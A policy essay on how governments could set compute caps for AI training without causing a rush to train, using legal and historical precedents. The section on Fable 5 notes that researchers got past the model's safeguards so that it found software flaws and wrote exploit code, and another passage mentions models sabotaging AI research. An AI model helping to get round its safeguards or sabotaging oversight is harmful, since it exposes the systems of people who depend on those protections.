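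British courts have accepted a published warning as fair notice. In his budget speech of March 2012, the chancellor, George Osborne, said he would act retrospectively against new ways of avoiding tax on house purchases, adding, "People have been warned." In 2013 Parliament passed a law that applied retrospectively from the day of the speech. Companies that had used an avoidance scheme in the meantime challenged the law, and the Court of Appeal rejected their case in 2015. Tax avoiders get little sympathy, however, and a judge might be kinder to a company that had trained a model openly and legally.

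To be usable, a warning also has to state the cap in FLOP, how to count FLOP, and the cutoff date. If governments issued a call for slower development as general as the AI employees' petition, a developer could not tell which runs it would have to give up. Fortune (2026) reported that the petition did not ask any company to slow down, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that signatories he had talked to didn't want a pause.

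Governments may also announce rules and never pass them. In 2013 a new Australian government found more than 90 announced tax changes that Parliament had not enacted, some of them years old. Taxpayers had to guess which ones to obey. Australia's Senate had tried to discourage such delays in 1988 by resolving that if a government took more than six months to publish a bill after announcing a tax change, the Senate would normally amend the bill to apply only from its publication date. A similar deadline for a compute cap would protect companies from an indefinite threat. But six months is very little time to negotiate a treaty between rival powers, and the deadline would give developers a reason to lobby for delay, and to rush their training if they thought the talks would overrun.

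### Freezing activity while writing the rules

City planners face the same problem when they start work on stricter building rules, because landowners may rush to build before the rules are ready. Many local governments respond with an interim moratorium, a temporary ban on building while they decide. A moratorium forbids rushed projects, whereas an early cutoff only makes them less valuable.

The leading American case concerns Lake Tahoe, where building was clouding the famously clear water. From August 1981, the regional planning agency stopped most building on the most sensitive land while it wrote a new plan. Two successive bans lasted 32 months in total. Landowners argued that the agency had taken their property, if only temporarily, and owed them compensation.

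In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a temporary ban on development does not automatically require compensation. Courts have to look at the circumstances, including the ban's length and its effect on owners. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that without such bans, landowners would have a reason to build quickly before a plan was ready, which would lead to "inefficient and ill-conceived growth". He also suggested courts should be especially sceptical of bans longer than a year.

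AI companies would have a weaker claim to compensation than the landowners in one respect, because they could still use their chips to serve customers during a freeze, while the owner of an empty plot could do little with it during the ban. But a treaty might easily take longer than a year to negotiate, and *Tahoe-Sierra* is a US decision, so courts in other countries might judge a freeze differently.

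Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can make emergency changes to the training limits only after the treaty is in force, and only if delay would be a security risk. These changes take effect immediately but lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China approve them. Developers would therefore get no notice of an emergency reduction in the cap, though they could have a year or more to prepare for the original cap.

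### Plan A's halt before negotiation

The AI Futures Project applies the idea of an interim freeze to AI in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Hamamoto's summary in *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), the American president proposes international cooperation on AI in 2029, and China accepts. Large data centre owners and chip makers declare their purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other. Meanwhile, all new training stops. Governments settle the principles for resuming training only in 2030, after most of the world has joined.

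Negotiating during the halt removes the long notice period between announcing a limit and enforcing it, so developers can't train larger models while the negotiations go on. But the scenario lets existing models keep running, with the start of the halt as the cutoff. Hamamoto's summary doesn't distinguish between models that are years old and any that companies finish the week before the halt.

Developers in the scenario could also see a halt coming. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, candidates offer bold plans, and the winner carries one out in 2029. The inauguration comes 74 days after election day. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, a company with a million H100s could complete a run of about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in that time. It could start before the election if polls clearly pointed to a winner.

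Plan A limits the commercial reward for such a run, because training resumes after about a year and companies must then publish almost all their AI research. If a lead is again worth $2 billion a year, a company that expected only a year's advantage would not spend $3 billion on rushing, but one that expected the halt to last much longer might. So might a government that wanted the model for its military. The authors' own estimates of the chance that Plan A happens currently range from 3% to 15%. With the figures used here, that is too low to justify a rush.

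Enforcing the halt would be difficult at first. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, estimates in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to get ready. Governments that called a halt sooner would have to rely on cruder checks, but waiting for the technology would give developers another sign that a halt was coming.

According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. American companies would face an earlier cutoff than Chinese ones, and Chinese developers could treat the American law as a warning. Kokotajlo argues that slowing the United States would slow China too, because Chinese progress builds largely on American work. This slowdown would reduce the advantage of the extra time, but Chinese companies could still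 run their chips at full capacity until their own cutoff.

Governments might also hesitate to halt training before they know what comes next. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements between the United States and China over which kinds of training to allow. One of the plan's authors replied that governments could handle disputes case by case, and that this would still be better than the present race. But without an agreed procedure or a deadline, the temporary halt could go on for years, and the country whose companies had the best models when the halt began would have the least reason to settle.

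## Training runs already under way at the cutoff

Some training runs will be partway through when any halt or cap takes effect, like Cedar in the invented treaty. If governments let companies finish runs they have already started, companies will try to start as many as possible before the cutoff.

### When a run has begun

A treaty could count a run as begun when the company reserves chips for it, takes the first training step, or has used a certain share of the planned compute. A company can meet any of these tests by making a minimal start just to qualify.

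Reserved chips are very weak evidence that a training run is under way, because AI companies buy years of computing power without assigning it to particular runs. Anthropic's $800 billion in chip contracts could cover almost any run it claimed to have started. If a run of 10²⁷ FLOP consists of 100,000 training steps, each a single adjustment of the weights, and takes 117 days on 100,000 H100s, the first step takes less than two minutes and leaves the weights almost random. The company could later change both the data and the method and still call it the same run.

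A minimum share of compute makes a token start more expensive:

| A run has begun after | Time needed | Runs the company could begin in 117 days |
|---|---|---|
| The first step | under 2 minutes | 100,000 |
| 5% of planned compute | 6 days | 20 |
| 50% of planned compute | 58 days | 2 |

This test works only if the company registers its plan in advance. Otherwise the company could describe a small run when inspectors measure progress and extend the run afterwards.

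The time allowed for finishing matters at least as much as the definition of a start. Under the 5% test, the company could begin twenty runs before the cutoff, but it would need about six more years to finish them all on the same chips. If the treaty allowed four months, the company could finish only one.

### Wind and solar projects before July 2026

American energy companies recently faced a similar deadline. A July 2025 law ended federal tax credits for wind and solar projects that enter service after 2027, but exempted projects that began construction by 4 July 2026. The credits are worth at least 30% of a project's cost.

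For years, a company could show that it had begun construction by doing significant physical work or by spending 5% of the total cost. On a $1 billion project, spending $50 million could secure a $300 million credit if the company finished it. In August 2025 the tax authority abolished the 5% test for all but small solar projects. Companies that met the test by 1 September were unaffected, according to Husch Blackwell's *Treasury Guidance Tightens "Beginning of Construction" Standards for Clean Energy Tax Credits*.

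The IRS's new guidance, *Beginning of Construction Requirements* (2025), lists what counts as physical work. Digging a foundation and installing racks for solar panels both count. Factory work can count if the company has a binding contract for the parts and the supplier doesn't normally keep them in stock. Arranging finance, getting permits and clearing the site don't count. The company also has to keep building, but the IRS assumes that it has done so if the project enters service within four calendar years after the year construction began.

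The guidance was supposed to ensure that companies had built a substantial portion of each project by the deadline. But it sets no minimum amount of work, so a company could still qualify by doing a little of the right kind.

A federal judge threw out the guidance on 6 June 2026 because the tax authority had not adequately explained why it dropped the 5% test (Groom, *US judge scraps Trump policy restricting wind, solar tax breaks*, Reuters, 2026). The ruling restored the old test unless a higher court intervened (Gibson Dunn, *Federal Court Vacates IRS Guidance Limiting Grandfathering Safe Harbor*, 2026). With less than four weeks left, one tax lawyer expected the ruling to have little effect on what companies did (interviewed in Acharya, *Solar, wind project impacts likely limited after court vacates IRS tax guidance*, 2026).

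Developers had begun many wind and solar projects by the cutoff for US clean energy tax credits. Groom (2026), in *Trump clean energy tax credit cutoff drives project rush*, reported an estimate that more than 200 gigawatts of solar projects had effectively secured the credits, nearly as much as all the solar capacity in the United States. Many still had no buyer for their power. Wind turbine orders reached a three-year high from April to June, according to Marketplace's *Wind energy projects boom as developers race to meet shorter deadlines* (2026), though demand from AI data centres was also driving new projects.

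Analysts expect this backlog to keep solar construction going until the end of the decade. A compute cap with an equally generous rule could leave AI companies finishing enormous training runs years after it took effect. AI companies would have an even stronger reason than energy companies to make nominal starts before the deadline, because an energy company that misses it can still build its project without the credit, while an AI company could not legally do the run.

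### Factories and building permits

The Montreal Protocol's exception for unfinished CFC factories was much harder to exploit. A country had to have provided for the factory in its laws before 1987, so it could not qualify by starting construction at the last minute. It also had to finish the factory by the 1990 deadline, and the extra output could not raise the country's yearly use of the gases above half a kilogram per person.

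A compute treaty could copy these terms by exempting only runs that a company had registered with an outside auditor before the announcement, setting a date for finishing them and limiting their total compute. This would be difficult because AI companies keep their training plans secret and have no official register to put them in, whereas the Soviet Union had a published five-year plan.

When a city changes its building rules, American property law lets a landowner with a "vested right" finish a project already under way under the old rules. In most states, the right requires a valid permit and substantial work or spending in reliance on it. California's Supreme Court applied this test strictly in *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976). Avco had spent more than $2 million preparing land for a coastal development, but it had no building permits when a new coastal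 law took effect, so the court required it to comply with that law.

In Washington State, by contrast, filing a complete permit application is enough to keep a project under the old rules. Courts don't have to decide how much work is substantial, but owners can secure the old rules before doing any work. For AI, the California approach would be safer, since a company would need both official approval and real progress before the cutoff. But no government currently issues permits for training runs, so a government taking this approach would have to set up a permit system at or before the announcement.

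### A run that is 40% done

Suppose a company plans a run of 10²⁷ FLOP costing $3 billion, and a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP takes effect when the run is 40% done. By then, the company has trained for 47 days on its 100,000 H100s, spent $1.2 billion and used 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It needs another 70 days and $1.8 billion to finish. The table shows four possible rules and how long the resulting model would stay ahead of new legal ones under each, calculated with the earlier formula.

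| Rule | Further training | Compute in the model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and delete | none | no model | none |
| Stop and keep the latest checkpoint | none | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 years |
| Finish up to the cap | none | 4 × 10²⁶, if the company may keep it | 1.3 years |
| Finish in full | 70 days | 10²⁷ | 2.1 years |

A rule that let existing runs continue up to the cap would not help this one, which passed the cap when it was 10% done. The rule would help only a company that had barely started, and that company could legally train a model of the same size without it.

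Letting the company keep the checkpoint gives it 60% of the lead it would get from the finished model, even though it has done only 40% of the training, because each further operation adds less than the one before. If a year's lead is worth $2 billion, the checkpoint is worth about $2.5 billion and the finished model $4.2 billion.

The checkpoint would be less useful in practice, because an interrupted run misses the final stages that a run planned to be shorter would include. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of pre-training, which noticeably improves the model, and do most reinforcement learning after that. A treaty could allow a short wind-down, such as an extra tenth of the compute already used. That would be 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take the company about five days.

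The choice of rule also affects how much a company loses by pausing to investigate a problem. If it has to delete an unfinished model, it could lose the whole run by pausing near the end. If it can keep the latest checkpoint, a two-week pause loses it only 12% of the planned compute. If it can finish the run, it loses only time. More lenient rules for unfinished runs therefore reduce the pressure to cut corners, but they also make starting a run more attractive.

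### The battleship *Mutsu*

The closest precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which had to deal with warships at every stage of construction. When the conference opened on 12 November 1921, the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap all the capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) they were building and start no more for ten years. Each could keep one recently completed ship, which for Japan would be the *Nagato*.

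The American list of unfinished ships to scrap included the *Nagato*'s sister, the *Mutsu*. Japan insisted that the *Mutsu* was complete. Its navy had commissioned the ship on 24 October, less than three weeks before the conference, and Japanese schoolchildren had donated money towards it. The navy also wanted at least 70% of American strength, according to 1914-1918-online, but Hughes was offering 60%. The chief Japanese delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, accepted the lower ratio but would not give up the *Mutsu*.

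By 30 November the talks were deadlocked. According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, Hughes, Kato and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, settled the dispute in private meetings in mid-December. Hughes said that if Japan kept the *Mutsu*, the United States and Britain would have to build too. Balfour wanted two very large battlecruisers of the new G3 design. Hughes insisted on a limit of 35,000 tons per ship, and Balfour gave way.

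The final terms are in H.M. Stationery Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924):

| Country | Newer ships it gained | Older ships it gave up in exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | *Mutsu* (33,800 tons) | *Settsu* |
| United States | two unfinished battleships (about 65,000 tons together) | *Delaware*, *North Dakota* (40,000 tons) |
| Britain | two ships not yet begun (up to 70,000 tons together) | *Thunderer*, *King George V*, *Ajax*, *Centurion* (91,500 tons) |

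One disputed ship led to exceptions for four more. The American and British exchanges hardly changed the two navies' combined tonnage, but they replaced old ships with much more powerful ones. A similar bargain over AI could be worse, because giving up old models in return for a larger new one does nothing to reduce the danger from the new one.

Token starts were also useful in bargaining. Britain formally ordered four G3s a few weeks before the conference. According to Navy General Board, historians agree that it did so purely to have something to bargain with, and that the Treasury never intended to pay for them. Britain then counted all four among the ships it was giving up. An AI company could similarly announce several giant training runs it never meant to finish, so that its government could offer to cancel them.

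The United States chose which of its unfinished ships to complete based on past spending. Hughes first proposed finishing the *Colorado* and the *Washington*, but later replaced the *Washington* with the *West Virginia* because the navy had spent more on the *West Virginia*. The navy stopped work on the *Washington* two days after the treaty was signed and about eighteen months before the treaty took effect, and eventually sank the hull in a weapons test.

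The treaty let each country save money by converting two capital ships that it would otherwise have scrapped, finished or not, into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The United States converted the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Japan chose the *Akagi* and *Amagi*, but an earthquake wrecked the *Amagi* in 1923, so Japan converted the *Kaga* instead. The *Akagi* and *Kaga* took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The negotiators had tried to limit the most powerful ships of their day, but this exception helped create carriers that mattered more in the next war.

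An AI company might likewise ask to finish a half-trained model for medicine or safety research. The MIRI draft lets its technical body exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities it considers safe, even when they exceed the cap. But a half-trained language model could be trained for many uses, and its owner could turn a medical model back into a general one far more easily than a navy could turn a carrier back into a battleship.

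### The halt in the MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, a government that discovers a training run above the limits must report it to the technical body and halt it, and the run may resume only if that body approves. The clause seems aimed mainly at illegal runs, but it would also apply to a run that was legal when it began.

The company would gain almost nothing by arguing that its checkpoint is an older model, because the draft would then allow only 10²³ FLOP of further training, which 100,000 H100s would use up in 17 minutes. The training rules don't require the company to delete the checkpoint, so the result would be close to stopping the run and keeping the checkpoint, with no time for a proper wind-down.

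Permission to resume a run would depend on politics, because the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions. China would have little reason to let an American company finish a model larger than any Chinese one. It might agree if a Chinese company also had a run to finish, which is how the three naval powers resolved the dispute over the *Mutsu*.

The company might also finish without permission. Governments have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to register their large clusters, while the run in the example needs only 70. An inspector who arrived after the run ended would find a complete model and have to work out whether the company had finished it before or after the cutoff.

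### Why governments may let companies finish

A government that has promised to stop unfinished runs may change its mind when it sees how little work is left. Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin analysed a similar problem with bank loans in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995). Suppose a bank lends $1 million to each project because it can't tell good ones from slow ones. A slow project repays $1.5 million, but only if the bank lends it another $1 million. The bank would have refused the first loan if it had known the project was slow, since it loses $500,000 on the two loans together. But once it has spent the first million, a second loan brings back more than it lends, so it lends again. Owners of slow projects expect this and apply for loans. Economists call this a soft budget constraint, a term János Kornai coined for socialist state companies that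 could count on a rescue.

The bank keeps funding slow projects because it rightly ignores money it can't get back, not because it regrets its earlier spending. This makes its threat to cut them off hard to believe.

The same logic applies to a training run. Let B be the value of the finished model to the company and its customers, H the harm the government expects from it, C the full cost of the run and x the share already spent. If an unfinished model is worthless, letting the company finish looks worthwhile when

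B − H > (1 − x) × C, which means x > 1 − (B − H) / C

Suppose B is $4 billion, H is $2 billion and C is $3 billion. The government would want to prevent the run before it starts, because the costs and harm exceed the benefit by $1 billion. Once the run is a third done, finishing it looks better than stopping it. A company that expects the government to reason this way needs only a 39-day head start on 100,000 H100s to reach that point. However, if the government thinks the harm would exceed the model's value, past spending can't make finishing worthwhile. The temptation to start early is therefore greatest for models that seem moderately dangerous, and it grows if officials underestimate the danger.

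Letting the company keep its checkpoint makes a halt easier to enforce. In the 40% example, finishing the run would raise the model's value by about $1.7 billion and cost another $1.8 billion, so the company would have little reason to lobby for permission. An order to delete the checkpoint would do more to discourage rushing if companies believed it, but the company in this example would have $4.2 billion to gain by getting the government to back down.

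Dewatripont and Maskin found that slow projects struggle to get more money when lending is spread among several banks, which discourages their owners from applying. Requiring both American and Chinese consent for an exception could discourage applications in the same way, since a company would have to persuade a rival government as well as its own. That protection can fail, as it did with the *Mutsu*. Each of the three naval powers could have refused the others' exceptions, but they all agreed once each had an exception of its own.

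## The threat to withdraw models trained before the cap

A government that can't stop every unfinished training run could still threaten to withdraw the finished models. If developers believed the threat, they would have much less reason to rush, and the government might never have to carry it out. But once people rely on a model, withdrawing it may look like a waste. Developers can foresee this, so they may doubt the threat.

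### Houses on a flood plain

Economists call a policy time-inconsistent if it is best to announce in advance but no longer best to carry out when the time comes. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem with houses on a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built there, and if people believed it would not build dams, they would live elsewhere. But people know that the government will protect the houses once there are enough of them, so they build, and army engineers then put up the dams.

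Suppose living by the river is worth $10 million to the residents, dams cost $30 million, and floods would otherwise do $50 million of damage. Before anyone builds, leaving the plain empty is best, because the dams would cost more than the residents gain. Once the houses are there, paying for dams is better than letting the houses flood.

The officials in this story aren't ignorant or short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott assume that they understand the effects of their decisions and want what is best for society. In a simplified version of the model, welfare S depends on what people do, a, and on the policy that follows, π. People act on the policy they expect, so the best policy to announce satisfies

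∂S/∂π + (∂S/∂a) × (∂a/∂π) = 0

The second term is the expected policy's effect through people's behaviour. By the time the government acts, people have already built their houses or stayed away, so the government drops that term and chooses the policy for which ∂S/∂π = 0. The two policies generally differ unless expectations don't change what people do, or that change doesn't affect welfare.

The same thing can happen with rollback. In the earlier example, the government would prefer that nobody train a model that costs $3 billion, is worth $4 billion and has an expected harm of $2 billion. But once the company has spent the money, withdrawing the model would destroy $4 billion of value to avoid $2 billion of expected harm. Withdrawal would make sense only if the expected harm exceeded $4 billion. The threat of rollback is therefore weak unless the model is clearly dangerous.

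A government may be even more tempted to be lenient about AI than about floods, because it has to pay for dams but at first pays nothing to leave a model in use. Customers would complain the day they lost the model, while any harm from keeping it might come years later or never.

Kydland and Prescott also discuss patents, where the government is tempted to be too harsh on inventors. Once someone has invented a product, other people would be better off if anyone could copy it, so the government has a reason to break its promise of a patent. Grandfathering is a similar promise. A government might offer it to get companies to register their largest models, and later use the register to decide which ones to withdraw. Companies that feared this would have a reason to hide their models.

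### How strong the threat has to be

The basic condition for a rush, V(1 − r) > C, assumes that rollback wipes out everything a developer gains from an exempted model. In practice the developer would earn something before the withdrawal, and the government could add a penalty. The developer should then rush if

V₁ + (1 − r)V₂ − rF > C

V₁ is what the model earns before the withdrawal date, V₂ is what it would earn afterwards, and F is a penalty that the developer pays only if it loses the model. For simplicity, the cap itself is certain here.

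Suppose V₁ is $5 billion, V₂ is $15 billion and C is $4 billion. Without a penalty, the threat of withdrawal would not stop the rush, because even a developer that was certain to lose the model would earn $5 billion first, more than the $4 billion cost of hurrying. With a penalty of $5 billion, the left side becomes 20 − 20r, which is greater than 4 as long as r is below 80%, so developers would give up the rush only if they put the chance of withdrawal at 80% or more.

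The general formula for this threshold is (V₁ + V₂ − C) / (V₂ + F), which gives:

| Penalty | Chance of withdrawal needed to prevent the rush |
|---|---|
| None | No chance is high enough |
| $1 billion | 100% |
| $5 billion | 80% |
| $10 billion | 64% |
| $17 billion | 50% |

An earlier withdrawal also helps, because it moves value from V₁ to V₂. If the government withdrew the model when it had earned only $1 billion, with $19 billion still to come, the threshold would be 84% without a penalty and 67% with a $5 billion penalty.

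But a government can't take back everything the developer gained from the model. The developer could have distilled it into smaller, legal models, or used it to find better algorithms. These gains belong in V₁ because the developer keeps them even if it deletes the model. The government may also find it hard to impose a large penalty on a company whose training was legal at the time, particularly if the fine would bankrupt it.

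### Making the threat believable

Kydland and Prescott favour fixed rules over case-by-case decisions. A treaty could set such a rule by making it illegal to run any model above the cap from a certain date. A government that wanted to be lenient would then have to change the law. But a strict rule ignores individual circumstances. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* points out that a firm rule against bailouts would leave even the victims of a very rare flood without help. A ban on running models above the cap could similarly take a useful model away from a hospital that had no part in the rush.

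Governments can also fail to enforce an automatic rule. In April 2024 the US Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok, which had about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold the app's American business by 19 January 2025. The app shut down for less than a day. President Donald Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement for about a year, until the threat of a ban brought about the sale of most of the business to investors.

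A government could instead leave the decision to an independent body, as many countries do with interest rates. The economist Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1985 that a society can benefit from a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. By the same logic, a government could put someone unusually cautious in charge of exempted models. Henderson describes the US Constitution and the independent courts that enforce it as another way to make promises credible. But AI companies would pressure such a body, and politicians could replace its members. Lifland and colleagues expect companies to pressure even assessors who only estimate a company's risk, and think it is hard to build an institution that can withstand that pressure.

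If the United States and China both promised to withdraw their models, each would have a reason to keep its word, because breaking it would let the other side keep its models too. An American president could tell angry customers that Chinese companies were giving up their best models as well. However, both governments would face complaints at home and might agree to be lenient together, roughly as the naval powers did when they exempted five ships in 1922. The side with the better models would also have more to lose from withdrawing them.

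Inspection would show each government whether the other was complying, but it would only help a government that still wanted to carry out its threat. The MIRI draft would at first give inspectors constant physical access to AI chips to check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. To enforce a rollback, inspectors would also have to tell which model was running. They could probably keep a withdrawn model out of large data centres, but they couldn't prove that its owner had deleted every copy, because a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a single portable drive.

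Another option is to require a deposit from every company with enough chips for a run above the cap. If the company lost its deposit, D, as soon as it finished such a run, it should rush only if

V₁ + (1 − r)V₂ > C + D

With the figures above and a 50% chance of withdrawal, a deposit of $8.5 billion would be enough to prevent the rush. If nobody believed the withdrawal threat, the deposit would have to be $16 billion. The government would collect the money before anyone depended on the model, and no customer would lose anything, so it would have less reason to relent. But it would need a law to collect deposits during the notice period, and a government that could pass one that quickly could probably ban large runs immediately instead.

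### Models that anyone can download

None of these measures works well once a developer has released a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. A government could only order the developer to stop offering the model and large domestic companies not to run it.

A believable threat might push developers to release their weights. Suppose a developer could earn $7 billion from an open model, mostly by selling services to users in countries that wouldn't enforce the withdrawal. With the $5 billion penalty and an 80% chance of withdrawal, keeping the model closed has an expected payoff of $4 billion, which only just covers the cost of hurrying. Releasing the weights brings in $7 billion for the same cost. The threat would then stop a rush to train a closed model but make it worthwhile to rush to train an open one. In this example, releasing the weights earns more than keeping the model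 closed once the chance of withdrawal is above 65%.

To prevent this, the government would have to penalise the release itself. If the developer were certain to pay it, a $5 billion penalty would cut the payoff from an open model to $2 billion, less than the cost of hurrying. But restrictions on open models are unpopular with the industry. When the US government considered limiting them in July 2026, Nvidia organised an open letter in protest, which OpenAI and Google also signed after some hesitation (Masnick 2026, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*).

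An American penalty also wouldn't bind foreign developers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that GLM-5.2, a free model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed in the same tier as the most expensive American ones. Companies that earn little from closed models would be the most likely to respond to the threat by releasing their weights, because they would lose less by doing so.

A company that wants to keep its weights secret can protect itself from the threat of withdrawal by signing up users as fast as possible, since a government will hesitate to withdraw a popular model. This gives the company another reason to launch before testing is complete.

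### Nineteen days in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order that used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night and left its older models online.

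The government acted after it learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same flaws. On the night of the order, three days after Fable's release, Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

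The government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Access to Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique over 99% of the time, and had promised the government more access to future models before release. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had led officials to reverse the decision.

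The episode leaves little doubt that a government can quickly withdraw a closed model. The US government used an existing legal power, and Anthropic, one of the most valuable private companies in the world, complied within hours. It seems to have complied because of the legal order, since Politico had reported that it resisted requests to take Fable down voluntarily, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had approved. It did so at the government's request, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026).

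There is much less evidence that a government could keep a model offline for years. Fable was offline for only nineteen days. If the $15 billion in the earlier example came in evenly over three years, a developer would lose about $260 million from nineteen days offline, far too little to stop it from rushing. Fable's users also had little time to become dependent on it. A model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would be harder to withdraw.

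The reversal isn't a clear case of time inconsistency, though, because the government had never threatened a permanent withdrawal. It had objected to a specific weakness, which Anthropic had largely fixed, so it may have planned to lift the controls all along. Officials also got something in return. One told Axios that the controls had been "effective" in making Anthropic work with the administration. A rollback under a compute cap would leave less room for such a deal, because a company can add a filter to its model but can't reduce the compute already used to train it.

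Developers could also conclude that their relations with the government matter more than the size of their models, and might then lobby harder instead of training less. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon for months, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the new system "arbitrary" and voiced suspicion that the order was partly meant to hurt the company. Axios' *AI+ Government* described American AI policy at the time as a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Investors may be easier to deter. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, suggested that the order could make them less enthusiastic about Anthropic's planned stock market listing, which would make it harder to raise money for a rushed run.

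Anthropic kept the weights throughout, so it could restore Fable within a day of the government's decision. If a treaty required deletion, a government could not reverse the withdrawal so easily, because nobody could legally train the model again. Deletion would therefore be the firmest commitment available, unless someone kept a hidden copy. But a government would be reluctant to destroy a model that its staff wanted to use, and federal agencies were among the first to get Mythos back.

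### Restricting the use of new models for AI research

A milder policy would leave exempted models on sale but limit what their owners could do with them. Lifland and colleagues suggest letting companies use an AI system for AI research only some months, perhaps nine, after it finishes training. Outside auditors would review what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The aim is to slow how quickly each model helps build a better one, and to delay the point at which a model could sabotage that work.

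Governments would find this rule easier to enforce than a withdrawal, because customers would lose nothing. The main loser would be the developer, which would lose only some of the model's value for a limited time. Because that loss would be limited, the rule would also do little to discourage a rush.

An exempted model worth $2 billion a year, with the 4.2-year lead calculated earlier, has a V of $8.4 billion. If half of that comes from AI research, waiting nine months would cost the developer $750 million, or 9% of V. The rule is also designed for companies that keep training larger models, so that the newest is always off limits. Under a cap with grandfathering, it would stop mattering within nine months of the cutoff, because every exempted model would by then be more than nine months old. Until then, a developer that finished its run a month earlier could start using the model for research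 a month earlier, which is a small extra reason to hurry.

Shorter waiting periods would take away even less. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for legal "speed limits" on AI systems that improve AI, and suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for such research. Anthropic has committed to 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated 60-day and 14-day waits with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and the 14-day wait by 37. The delays were this short because companies kept using their previous model, which was only slightly worse. These results assume no cap, but they suggest that a waiting period on its own leaves most of a new model's research value intact.

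A stricter version would reduce the prize much more. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes a lag, such as the nine-month rule, from a freeze, which bans AI research with any model above a fixed level of ability. In the example, a freeze that lasted as long as the cap would remove all the research value and cut V in half, to $4.2 billion. That is less than the $4.5 billion cost of hurrying, so the developer would no longer rush. The freeze would not affect a government that wanted the model for military use or a company that cared only about sales.

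In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes starting the waiting period at public release, so that no model could help build its successor until it had been publicly available for at least 90 days. This would let outsiders discover problems before the model helped with research. But before a cap, it would also reward companies for quickly releasing a rushed model, and the more people used that model, the harder it would be for a government to withdraw it.

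## Continued training of exempted models

Restricting how companies use an exempted model does not settle whether they may keep improving it. If they are allowed to, a large base model (one that has finished pre-training but little else) becomes much more valuable, and developers have a stronger reason to finish one before the cutoff.

### What further training can add

Besides fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a developer can continue a model's pre-training on new text, such as recent news or computer code.

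According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and got about 18 months of progress from reinforcement learning and other post-training. If a cap in mid-2024 had exempted GPT-4o and allowed unlimited further training, OpenAI could have made much the same progress.

Some of these gains are cheap. In a 2023 survey, Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated that most techniques for improving a finished model raised test scores as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The survey also covered techniques that don't change the weights, such as giving a model tools.

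The earlier formula for an exempted model's lead assumed that the model stays the same while its rivals' methods improve. If further training can bring a fraction b of each year's progress to an old model, the lead lasts longer:

t = log₃(E / K) / (1 − b) years

For a model of 10²⁷ FLOP under a cap of 10²⁵, the lead is 4.2 years if b is zero and 8.4 years if b is a half. At $2 billion a year, V doubles from $8.4 billion to $16.8 billion if the cap lasts that long. Nobody has measured b for the largest models. It probably depends on whether the treaty allows continued pre-training, because Patel and Han's experiments suggest that much of the progress comes from better pre-training data.

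Permission to keep training after the cutoff would also change how a developer used the notice period. Suppose reinforcement learning normally takes 30% of the compute in a 10²⁷ FLOP run. A developer that could postpone this stage until after the cutoff could spend all 10²⁷ FLOP on pre-training, about 1.4 times as much as it otherwise would.

### How much training now comes after pre-training

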